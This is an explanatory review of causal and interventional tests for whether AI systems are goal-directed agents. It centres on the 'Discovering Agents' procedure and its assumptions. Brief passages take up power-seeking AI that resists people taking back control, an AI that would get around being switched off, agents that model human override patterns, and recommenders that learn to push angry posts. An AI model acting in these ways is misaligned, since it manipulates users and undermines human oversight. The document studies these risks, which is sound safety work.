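# Interventional and causal tests for agency in AI systems

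## Three ways to tell whether a system is an agent

In an interventional test for agency, the tester changes part of a system's situation, such as the effects of its actions or the location of its apparent goal, and checks whether its behaviour changes as a goal-seeker's would. "Agency" has many meanings in philosophy and computer science. Here it means goal-directedness, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe in *Agency from a causal perspective* as "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". Candidates for testing include thermostats, mice, companies, game-playing programs and AI agents built from language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it).

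Much of the demand for such tests comes from the worry that advanced AI might seek power. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that because power is useful for many objectives, a capable system that plans in pursuit of a bad one would have an incentive to gain power over people and to hold on to it when they try to take it back. Ordinary technical failures don't involve this kind of resistance. Contamination from a nuclear accident, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't adapt to defeat the cleanup.

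The argument applies only to systems that do what Carlsmith calls agentic planning. Such a system "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and bases those plans on models of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo and MuZero, two programs that plan their moves in board games, also qualify, but thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires don't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it does so to promote some objective of its own.

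The cases in between are less clear. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith thought it an open question whether it was acting in light of long-term consequences. He also remarked that a language model might be planning as it generates text, and that we might not be able to tell from its outputs. He explicitly does not assume that planners are easy to recognise. That gap was tolerable in 2021, but language-model agents now operate web browsers, computers and financial platforms, and the unclear cases are the ones people most want to classify.

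Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, divide existing attempts to detect goals into those that rely on behaviour and those that probe a system's internals, meaning its activations and computations. Interventional tests usually count as behavioural, because the tester still records behaviour. But observing a system and intervening in its situation require different access and support different conclusions, so it makes more sense to distinguish three kinds of evidence: observed behaviour, internals, and response to intervention.

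### Watching what a system does

The easiest way is to watch the system, which requires only a record of what it did and some knowledge of the circumstances. The best-known way to infer a goal from such a record comes from philosophy. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. The strategy works on people almost all the time, on chess computers, and even on clams. Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

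Dennett saw that the intentional stance seems to work even on furniture. A lectern behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He answers that the stance adds no predictive power in this case, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and had to invent the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance often yields predictions that no other practical method can. Rajcic and Søgaard would say that even then it only shows how well a model fits the system, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett is less sceptical. He holds that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it then predicts well is a matter of objective fact.

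Systems that succeed by luck are harder to rule out. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the aim is to reduce the flow of water, a tester who judged by results would have to give the rock a perfect score. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it. The paper raises this example as an objection to recognising agents by how far an objective compresses the description of their behaviour, because that method considers only what a system actually does.

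When it isn't obvious whether a system is an agent, its outward behaviour may not settle the question. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for their clients, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. The discount alone doesn't show which method was used. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone in effect defines agency as behaviour, and risks confusing mimicry with agency. Language models could be mimicking agency, because they learn from text that people wrote while pursuing goals. By contrast, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. It also notes the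 objection that their outputs may not reflect any stable internal states that function as beliefs.

### Looking inside

One way to tell whether a system is an agent is to look inside it instead of guessing from the outside. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an "optimizer" entirely by its internal process. The system must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function", and it must represent that function explicitly. This is internal search, in which a system generates candidate actions or plans, scores them against an objective and picks one that scores well.

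Hubinger and colleagues make clear that a system's behaviour cannot show whether it meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the only search involved was done by the person who designed the cap. We can always write down an objective that the cap's behaviour maximises, even if it is only to behave like a bottle cap, but we learn nothing from doing so.

Carlsmith sets a looser standard, partly in response to this definition. He requires only that a system do something close enough to planning that we can predict its behavior correctly by assuming it plans. It does not need to represent an objective explicitly. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system's internals and still disagree about whether it is the kind of system to worry about. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that coherently pursue an objective, and they leave open whether search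 is necessary or sufficient for that.

Checking for internal search requires what auditors call white-box access, which covers the network's weights (the numerical settings produced by training), its architecture and its full activations. Outsiders seldom get this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs, and even that is at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluators tend to get days with a model when they would want weeks, and that they often cannot verify the information they are given.

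When researchers have full access to a system, they sometimes find planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence of planning inside a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and contrasts this with the purely behavioural evidence in most work on reasoning in neural networks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews that result and another on the chess program Leela, in which researchers found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead. It criticizes such findings as specific to the task and to a fixed distance of look-ahead. For Leela, the researchers trained small detectors to pick out chess moves in the activations, so they had to know beforehand what a plan would consist of. For an agent that negotiates a contract or operates a computer, it is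 much less clear what a detector should identify.

### Changing the situation

The third kind of evidence is that a system would act differently if it knew that the world worked differently. Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents are systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons", meaning that an agent does something because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it wants. If that explanation is true, the agent would have done something else had the action not led to that outcome, which a tester can check. The rock's behavior does not depend on its outcomes in this way. Dennett had already described something similar in his richer examples. When the surroundings of a perceptive and versatile system change, he wrote, the system will in effect notice, and its internal state will change in response.

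A record of past behaviour is poor evidence of whether a system would act differently in a situation that has not arisen. A tester can often create that situation, which requires control over the system's circumstances but not access to its internals. A tester with black-box access can choose the inputs, and one who runs an AI agent in a simulated environment can also change the environment. If a system adapts only through further training, the tester must also be able to retrain it.

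Disturbing a system at random is not enough to test for agency, because the tester needs to know in advance how a goal-seeker would respond to the particular change. Cherep and colleagues recount a comparison in simulated robotics between learned walking controllers and a very simple oscillator that ignores the sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got sharply worse and the oscillator performed as before. The noise revealed a difference that the benchmark scores had not, but the oscillator held up because it wasn't responding to anything, which is not a sign of agency.

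### A firm and its price

Kenton and colleagues' example of a system moved by reasons is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more or less sensitive to price and the firm knew, it would probably charge a different price.

Suppose two shops in similar towns sell the same mug, which costs them £4, and each can charge £8 or £10. At £10, a shop sells 100 mugs a week and makes £600 profit. At £8, it would sell 120 and make £480. Both shops charge £10, so their accounts are identical, but one chose the price by looking for the more profitable option, while the other follows a rule left by the owner's father, to charge cost plus £6.

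A causal model of either shop is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. The variables here are the cost of a mug, its price, the number sold and the profit. Sales depend on the price, and profit depends on cost, price and sales. The shop's decision rule determines the price from what the shop observes when it decides, such as the cost. The model is causal because it also predicts the effects of interventions, which are changes that set a variable from outside or replace one of the rules.

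Studying a shop's accounts more carefully may not reveal its goal. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a note by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives "What happens if we double the price?" as an example of a question that sales data alone cannot answer. Pearl and Mackenzie explain why in *The Book of Why*. The last time the price was that high, the product may have been scarce and every other shop may have raised its price too. A shop that doubles its price on purpose, while its competitors do nothing, could see a very different result. Inferring a goal from a record is difficult for the same reason. If mug prices fell during a recession, the shops may have been responding to customers who were spending less. But the cost of mugs may also have fallen in those months, and then the cost-plus shop would have cut its price as well.

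The choice of intervention matters. If a regulator forces both shops to charge £8 for a week, the tester learns about the customers but nothing about the shops. If the supplier raises the cost of a mug to £5, the cost-plus shop will raise its price to £11, but its decision rule will stay the same. The useful intervention changes how much profit each price brings in. For example, customers might become more price-sensitive, so that only 60 mugs a week sell at £10 while 110 would sell at £8. Charging £10 now makes £360 a week, and charging £8 would make £440. The profit-seeking shop switches to £8 once it finds this out, while the cost-plus shop stays at £10. Like the rock, the cost-plus shop only happened to fit its earlier circumstances, whatever the father may have intended when he made the rule.

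Kenton and colleagues base their formal definition on this pattern. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its full set of decision rules) if its actions influenced the world differently. The test doesn't show how the first shop arrived at £8. The owner may have worked out the profit at each price and chosen the more profitable one, which would be internal search, or may have tried £8 for a week and liked the takings. Whether that difference matters is a separate dispute.

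A shop that stays at £10 may still be seeking profit. If sales at £10 had fallen only to 90, with sales at £8 still at 120, £10 would have remained the better price (£540 against £480), and a perfect profit-seeker would have kept it. The tester therefore has to choose a change large enough to alter which action is best. The shop also has to hear about the change, because a profit-seeking owner who was on holiday when the customers changed would look just like the one with the inherited rule. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, makes this point with the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn and can choose a different watering policy only if someone tells him about a change to the grass before he decides. Cherep and colleagues draw a similar warning from past research on animal minds, where failure to detect a capacity has often had more to do with the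 method than with the animal.

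## How causal experiments identify agents and their goals

In the example of the two mug shops, the tester already knew that the price was a decision and that profit was the goal to check, but a tester with an unfamiliar system may know neither. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., preprint 2022, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023) describes a procedure that requires only a list of variables and the ability to intervene on them. The tester uses the results to work out which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

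The procedure produces a game graph, a diagram that marks each variable as a decision, a utility (something an agent wants for its own sake) or chance (everything else). AI safety researchers were already drawing such diagrams by hand to work out what a system has an incentive to do. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the diagram is right, and that mistakes in it carry over into the safety analysis.

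### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse has to choose without seeing where the cheese is.

A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. It can keep its footing and find the cheese on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or it can slip and find the cheese on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance of getting the cheese is 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it goes left. If the tester moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should go left.

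In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the original setting. Going right is therefore better when p and q are both above one half or both below it.

| p (moves as intended) | q (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
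| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

When p is 0.25, the mouse usually slips on the ice and ends up on the wrong side, so it should aim away from the cheese. When p falls only to 0.60, the mouse reaches the cheese less often but should still aim for it. The shop likewise had no reason to lower its price, because it had lost too few customers to make that worthwhile.

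### Changing the rules of the situation

The model has three object-level variables, which describe what happens: the direction the mouse chooses, its new position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these a mechanism variable, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for position is p, the slipperiness of the floor. The one for getting the cheese is q, which determines how likely each position is to contain cheese. The one for direction is the mouse's decision rule.

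A tester can intervene at either level. Placing the mouse in the left square is an object-level intervention, and it leaves the floor as slippery as before. Scattering grit on the ice is a mechanism intervention because it changes how slippery the floor is.

The difference between mechanism and object-level interventions is easiest to see if the tester repeatedly puts the mouse back in the middle square and the mouse learns only from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention changes the floor in every round, so the mouse can adapt. The tester finds the new decision rule by watching many rounds (strictly, infinitely many) after the mouse's behaviour has settled. An object-level intervention happens in only one round, after the mouse has settled on a rule, so the mouse can't adapt to it.

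This way of separating the levels assumes that rules change slowly and events happen quickly. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Roman Leventov objects that people can change their whole policy in response to a single event. Anyone who deals with them may know this and plan for it. He argues that a model of such agents would need arrows from events to rules as well as from rules to events.

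With several agents, the tester also has to consider who knows about a change. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) note that earlier theory assumed that either every agent saw an intervention before choosing a policy or none did, and they extend it to interventions that only some agents see. In one of their examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm decides whom to hire but can observe only education. If the university made its courses easier without the firm knowing, lazy workers might enrol while the firm carried on hiring as before.

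Most work on causal models assumes that mechanisms don't respond to one another. In the standard example, some countries have more mountains than others, but the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. The mouse's decision rule, however, changes with the floor and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues look for agents by testing for such links between mechanisms.

### Telling means from ends

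A link alone doesn't show what the mouse wants. Its decision rule responds both to how slippery the floor is and to the odds on the cheese, but the mouse presumably cares about the cheese and not the floor. To separate the two, the tester has to cut some of the causal connections and see whether the mouse still adapts.

Cutting a variable off from its causes means changing its mechanism so that it no longer depends on them. For example, the tester could toss a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up. As with any mechanism intervention, the mouse needs a chance to learn about the change.

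Now take any arrow from the mechanism of one variable, the source, to the mechanism of another, the responder. Kenton and colleagues call this arrow a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. The responder's mechanism still responds to the source's mechanism when the tester cuts the source off from everything that it affects. (It is enough for this to happen under one way of making the cut.)
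2. The responder's mechanism does not respond to the source's mechanism when the tester cuts the responder off from everything that it affects. (This has to hold under every way of making the cut.)

The edge from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's decision rule is terminal. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the tester has nothing to cut there and the mouse still adapts to q. Next, the tester stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position, perhaps with a conveyor belt that carries it to a random square whatever it chooses. Left and right now give the same chance of cheese, wherever the cheese is likely to be, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule when q changes, and the response disappears.

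The arrow from the position mechanism to the decision rule fails the first condition. When the tester hands out cheese by coin toss, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats. Changing the ice then doesn't affect anything the mouse wants, so the mouse stops adapting to p. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

The second condition rules out cases where one mechanism responds to another for no purpose. Suppose a wiring fault in the laboratory makes the floor icier whenever the tester raises the odds of cheese on the right. The floor's mechanism then responds to the cheese's mechanism, and the first condition holds because getting the cheese has no further effects. But the floor would still get icier if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got cheese, so the edge between the two mechanisms isn't terminal and the test doesn't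 identify the floor as an agent.

### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 combines these tests into a complete experimental procedure. To find out whether one variable directly affects another, the tester holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. If it does, the tester draws an arrow from the first to the second. The tester repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, including both mechanisms and object-level variables.

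A test can miss an effect if the other variables are held at the wrong values. With p fixed at 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 flips the mouse's rule and reveals an arrow. With p fixed at 0.5, changing q makes no difference, because the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it does. The algorithm therefore tries every combination of settings before it rules out an arrow.

The algorithm then checks the tester's sorting of the variables. Arrows may run only between object-level variables, between mechanisms, or from a mechanism to the one object-level variable it governs. If the experiments show any other arrow, such as one from an object-level variable to a mechanism, the algorithm stops with an error. Otherwise the tester goes through the arrows between mechanisms, makes the cuts, and marks the terminal edges.

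Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. It labels a variable as a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, as a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one, and as a chance variable otherwise. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or in a chain.

The mouse example has only one terminal edge, from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. The procedure therefore classifies the mouse's direction as a decision, its position as a chance variable, and getting the cheese as a utility, and it identifies one agent. Two mice in separate boxes, each with its own cheese, would produce two unconnected terminal edges, and so two agents. Kenton and colleagues also check a case with no agents, in which one variable causes a second, which causes a third. No mechanism responds to another, so the procedure finds no decisions or utilities.

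A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting from a game graph and deriving which links between mechanisms the experiments should find. A modeller who has drawn a diagram by hand can use these predicted links to check it.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the correct game graph, including which agent each decision and utility belongs to, if the system satisfies five assumptions. In plain words:

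1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and its decisions and utilities form a single cluster, linked by the effects of the decisions on the utilities. Different agents' clusters don't connect.
2. Whatever the tester changes, every agent takes the change into account and chooses the best rule available to it, given what the other agents do, in every situation where it might have to decide.
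3. An agent that has several equally good rules always picks among them in the same fixed order.
4. No mechanism has an incoming terminal edge unless it is a decision rule.
5. The tester can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and can fix a variable that has no causes at any value.

The proof shows why the method needs such strong assumptions. In it, an agent's decision affects its utility through a long chain of other variables. The tester first makes each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives a utility of 0. A perfect optimiser chooses 1. The tester then reverses the last link so that choosing 0 gives the higher utility, and the agent switches. Finally, the tester cuts the decision off from its effects. Every rule is now equally good, and the fixed order keeps the agent from switching arbitrarily.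 The edge therefore meets both conditions, and the tester has identified the decision and the utility.

Kenton and colleagues say that the assumption about clusters rules out interesting cases, while the others are "more benign". The assumption of perfect choice seems less benign than they suggest. Suppose p falls to 0.49 while q stays at 0.9. Going left now gives cheese 50.8% of the time and going right 49.2%, so a perfect optimiser would switch. A real mouse would need many thousands of attempts to notice the difference, and might well die before switching. If it doesn't switch, the tester has learned that it is an imperfect optimiser, which is true of every animal, firm and trained network.

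The assumption of fixed tie-breaking is also doubtful for trained systems. The same network, trained twice from different random starting points, may settle on different behaviours that score equally well. A tester who changed something between the two runs could mistake the difference for a response to the change. Training many copies under each condition would help but is expensive.

A tester who has written a simulation can impose almost any rule on any variable, because every rule in it is code. Someone testing a recommender on the public can't, because they don't control how people change their minds after reading a post. The assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges is harder to violate. If something else did adapt for the sake of its effects, the procedure would label it a decision, and under this definition of agency that label wouldn't obviously be wrong.

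Kenton and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee that asks for much less. The procedure will find a decision if:

- the list of variables includes the agent's goal or some step on the way to it
- the goal or step matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour
- the tester can make a change that alters which policy is best
- the agent is able to respond to that change.

The tradeoff is that the procedure may also find decisions where there are none. An experiment on a real system might meet these conditions, but a positive result would still need checking for false alarms.

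### Shared goals and indirect influence

Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which their own method produces the wrong diagram. Both break the assumption about clusters.

One example is the assistance game, a model of a robot that helps a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. The human and the robot each make two decisions and share the same utility. The human knows their own preferences, while the robot sees only what the human does. When the tester changes how the utility works, all four decision rules respond to it as an end in itself, so all four have a terminal edge from the same source. Algorithm 2 therefore assigns all four decisions to a single agent.

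Kenton and colleagues believe the experiments find the right arrows here and the error occurs when Algorithm 2 sorts them into agents. They suggest looking for circular dependencies among the decision rules. One agent with a good memory can work out its rules in order, from its last decision back to its first. A human and a robot may not be able to do this, because what the robot should infer when the human points at a cup depends on when the human points, and when it is worth pointing depends on what the robot will infer. A circular dependency like this would suggest two agents, but Kenton and colleagues leave the idea for future work.

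It isn't absurd to describe a human and a perfectly loyal robot as a team with one goal, but a tester who wants to know whether the robot has goals of its own needs to treat them as separate agents. The tester could also mistake the two for one agent when their goals differ. If the tester records only whether the joint task succeeded, success at that task is the only utility the experiments can find, even if the robot also has another goal.

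The other failure involves an agent whose decisions affect its goal only because someone else anticipates them. For example, a teacher might want her students to study chapter three. She chooses which chapter the exam will cover, and the students choose what to study before they see the exam. The exam itself can't affect what they studied, but they will study chapter three if they know she always examines it.

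Algorithm 1 misses this because it tests one link at a time with everything else held fixed, including the students' decision rule. With that rule fixed, the teacher can't affect what they study, so she has no reason to respond if the tester changes which chapter she wants them to learn. The procedure identifies the students as agents but labels the teacher's decision and her utility as chance variables. In Kenton and colleagues' abstract version, two agents affect each other's utilities, and the method finds only one of them.

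This is a serious gap, because influencing others by being predictable is a common strategy, used in threats, promises and reputations. Mishra and colleagues study a closely related strategy, commitment, in which one agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use their own decision rules in this way, and how to extend Algorithm 2 to find them.

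### A recommender that models its user

The method has been most useful for checking diagrams that people had already drawn. One of these concerned recommender systems, which decide which posts or videos to show someone. Critics worry that a system rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed a remedy: reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for the user's actual clicks.

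In their diagram, the system looks at a model of the user's original opinions, chooses a post, and receives a score for predicted clicks. The post may change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions don't affect the score. They concluded that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions, so they judged the design safe.

Kenton and colleagues consider what would happen if people reacted differently to the posts they saw. Engineers commonly build a user model by training it to predict clicks from records of past behaviour. If angry posts make readers angrier, and angry readers click more, the records will contain many clicks after angry posts. The model will learn to predict those clicks, and the recommender will learn to show angry posts. If angry posts had bored people instead, both the records and the recommender's policy would have been different.

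The mechanisms are therefore linked in a chain, from how posts change people's opinions, to how the model predicts clicks, to the recommender's decision rule. Because the recommender's policy depends on how its posts change people, Kenton and colleagues say the recommender can be seen as influencing them in a goal-directed way. The game graph leaves out the mechanisms, so the changed opinions look like a harmless side effect.

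The link into predicted clicks also illustrates the conditions for a terminal edge. The way the model predicts clicks responds to the way people change their minds. But predicted clicks have no further effects in this diagram, so there is nothing to cut, and the response continues. The edge therefore fails the second condition, and the procedure correctly does not label predicted clicks as a decision.

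Kenton and colleagues think the 2021 proposal was probably based on a different way of predicting clicks that does not depend on how recommendations change people. In that case, the link would be absent and the original conclusion could stand. But the same game graph fits both designs, even though only one gives the recommender an incentive to change people in particular ways. They conclude that it is safe to infer incentives from a game graph only when no mechanism other than a decision rule responds to another mechanism.

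Leventov disputes how they draw this example. He argues that the user model is a rule inferred from the user's behaviour, so a diagram that treats it as an ordinary variable mixes the two levels. In his version, the troublesome link exists if the click predictor is learned from data, but need not exist if engineers use a fixed formula. The disagreement is about notation, and the practical advice remains much the same, which is to find out where the predictions come from before calling the recommender safe.

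Another example is an AI agent whose actions a human can override. In the game graph, the agent's decision affects the world only through the action actually taken, which may be the human's. An agent that knows how the human tends to intervene will usually do better by taking this into account, so its decision rule responds to the override rule. An earlier diagram by Langlois and Everitt drew the agent's policy as an ordinary variable, which could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. Separate mechanism variables make it clear that the agent may know the general pattern of overrides without knowing whether the human will override a particular action.

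### Running the experiments

All of these examples are thought experiments. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum summary, a reader asked how much computation the method would need. Kenton replied that he had not considered the question in detail but thought it would take on the order of N² steps for N variables. That is about the number of ordered pairs of variables. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, and therefore 30 ordered pairs.

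But the tester may have to examine each pair under every combination of settings for the other variables, which can take far more than N² experiments. Even if each of the six variables had only two possible settings, a full search would take up to 192 experiments. With twenty such variables, the maximum would be more than ten million. Some of these experiments would also require the tester to wait until a system had finished learning. These figures are for the worst case, since the tester can stop examining a pair as soon as an effect appears, and the paper points to faster methods that rely on further assumptions.

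Kenton suggested that a tester could reduce the work by using fewer, broader variables. He expected the test to still show whether there is any agent, but not how many there are or which variables count as decisions and utilities. He had no results to support this.

Ryan Carey, another researcher on causal models of incentives, raised a more basic difficulty in the same discussion: the method works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with that division. He thought the paper was better at showing how hard it is to identify agents than at showing how to do it in practice. Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division and pointed to an appendix about a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. If the tester knows the object-level variables in each round, then whatever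 carries over between rounds, such as the program's policy and the rule that generates the rewards, can serve as the mechanisms. This approach is more helpful for systems that face the same situation many times than for those that face it only once.

Everitt wrote that the main value of the work was to clarify concepts such as influence, incentive and agency, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". Leventov replied that this seemed inconsistent with the paper's references to empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He said it mattered that someone could run the experiments in principle, because this gives the concepts a definite meaning, but that an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment was "not possible, at least not yet".

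The recommender example supports Everitt's view because asking what an experiment would show was enough to find the flaw in the original diagram, without running one. The preprint's abstract presented an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

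No published work appears to have applied the two algorithms to a real system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls the procedure "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice" and objects that it gives a yes-or-no answer when agency seems to come in degrees. MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both that paper and *Discovering Agents*.

Later work, including two theoretical papers, has mostly used the ideas but not the algorithms. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what an agent intends by how it would adapt its behaviour to changes in its environment. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses mechanism variables to compare theories of rational choice, with the help of a puzzle in which someone has already predicted what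 the agent will do.

*Unsupervised agent discovery*, a post on LessWrong, describes a program that looks for agents without intervening on anything. It searches records of a simulated world for groups of variables that are largely shielded from everything else. The program tended to merge simulated agents into one when they shared resources, and it also merged separate machines that behaved identically. The post mentions the interventions in *Discovering Agents* as a promising way to establish the causal structure, but treats them as out of scope. It also says the program can't yet find agents in real-world data.

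Experiments on language-model agents have come closer to the method. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) changes the information that should decide an agent's next action and checks whether the action changes to match. It also changes irrelevant details and checks that the action stays the same. These are interventions on a working AI system with predictions made in advance, but they test whether actions follow the relevant information and do not look for terminal edges or goals. The paper states that it does not claim the models are agents.

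## Whether the system adapts or only the process that made it

An intervention can reveal an agent only if the agent has a chance to respond, so it matters whether the change comes before or after the agent settles on a decision rule. In the theory of causal games, agents choose their rules in light of a pre-policy intervention, but after a post-policy intervention they keep their existing rules, even if those rules no longer make sense. Kenton and colleagues identify pre-policy interventions with mechanism interventions and post-policy ones with object-level interventions. Their procedure relies on agents adapting to the pre-policy kind.

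This is rarely a problem with people. If a tester tells a shopkeeper that her customers have changed, the shopkeeper can choose a new rule that afternoon. But the makers of a simple device fix its rule at the factory, so any change the buyer makes comes too late to affect the rule.

### Thermostats and trained policies

Kenton and colleagues' example is a thermostat. Suppose it is set to 20°C and switches the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warmer. An electrician then rewires the heater so that it cools the room. When the room is at 18°C, the thermostat switches the heater on, the room drops to 17°C, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. A goal-seeker that knew about the rewiring would keep the heater off. The thermostat keeps its old rule, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent.

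Cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, has a broader definition of an agent that includes thermostats, because it counts anything whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer and may well keep the room at 20°C. The best rule is still to switch the heater on when the room is cold, just as the mouse on the ice should still aim for the cheese when the floor gets only a little more slippery. If someone rewires the heater, the best rule changes, but the thermostat can't change the rule it uses.

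If a thermostat's designers had known that heaters would cool rooms, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with its creation process (the design, training or evolution that produced it) is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not.

Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, in the same way. Suppose engineers train a program to control the mouse on the ice, and it learns to go right. They then stop training and freeze the program, so its parameters no longer change. A tester now makes the ice more slippery, which cuts the chance of moving as intended from 75% to 25%. The frozen program still goes right, and gets the cheese 30% of the time instead of 70%. A program trained on the more slippery ice would have learned to go left. Kenton and colleagues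 conclude that the training process is an agent and that the trained policy, here the frozen program, "in general" is not.

### What the creation process explains

Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they defend it as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This seems right as an explanation. A full account of why a thermostat turns on the heater in a cold room includes the people who wanted to be warm. It can also be right to test a system together with the process that made it. If a company retrains its recommender every night on the day's clicks, the recommender and its training together will respond to changes in the public, and a regulator would want to know which changes they respond to.

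A test that requires retraining the system under changed conditions is much less helpful to someone who has one deployed model and wants to know whether that model is an agent. Few outsiders could retrain it, even if they had the money. Retraining would also produce a different system, whose behaviour shows what the training process responds to. The tester would have to argue separately that the original model has the same goal.

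That argument can fail. A program trained in a maze where the cheese always sits under a lamp may learn to head for the lamp. If a tester moves the cheese away from the lamp and retrains, the new program learns to go to the cheese. The experiment correctly identifies cheese as what the training process selects for, but the program already in use still goes to the lamp.

If the test includes the process that created a system, almost everything people make also passes. Manufacturers would make wider caps if bottles had wider necks, so a bottle cap and its designer pass the test together. Even the rock that blocks the pipe would pass if a plumber had chosen it for that purpose. A positive result for a system and its creators therefore can't distinguish a bottle cap from an AI system that would find a way around someone trying to switch it off. Carlsmith's worry about power-seeking is about systems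 like this AI, which have to adapt after they are built.

### The reflex and the ant

Ryan Carey raised doubts about dividing variables into object-level ones and mechanisms in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum summary. One of his two questions about living things was what counts as a policy. A spinal reflex jerks a hand back from a hot stove, and it isn't clear whether that reflex is a decision rule or just part of the body's wiring.

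Carey's other question was what should count as the system's information about its own influence. An action can't go back in time to cause itself, so only a representation of what the action would do can shape the policy. He asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be to count. He suspected that these questions have no objectively right or wrong answers.

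Everitt replied that evolution under other conditions would have given people other reflexes. He therefore traced the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution" and held that it gets its agency from there, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He said the same about the ant.

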